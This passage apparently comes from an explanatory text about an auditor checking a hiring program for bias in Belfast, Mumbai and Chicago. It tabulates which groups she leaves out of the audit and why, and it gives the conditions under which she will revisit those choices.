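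| Belfast | Irish Travellers as a separate group | Too few applicants; she interviews a support group |
| Mumbai | Disability | Few applicants disclose it; she has disabled people try out the application process |
| Mumbai | HIV status and transgender identity | Disclosure is risky and numbers are tiny |
| Mumbai | Individual castes within the official categories | Thousands of names, with few applicants in each |
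| All three | Body weight | No local law lists it, and the program sees no photographs |

Some of these reasons are temporary. If the company starts scoring video interviews, the program will process images of applicants' bodies, and weight will have to go back on the list. She sets the Chicago review for January 2027, when the new Illinois law takes effect. In Mumbai, she waits for the caste figures from the 2027 census, which should show which castes rarely apply. She repeats the audit in all three cities whenever the supplier retrains the program.
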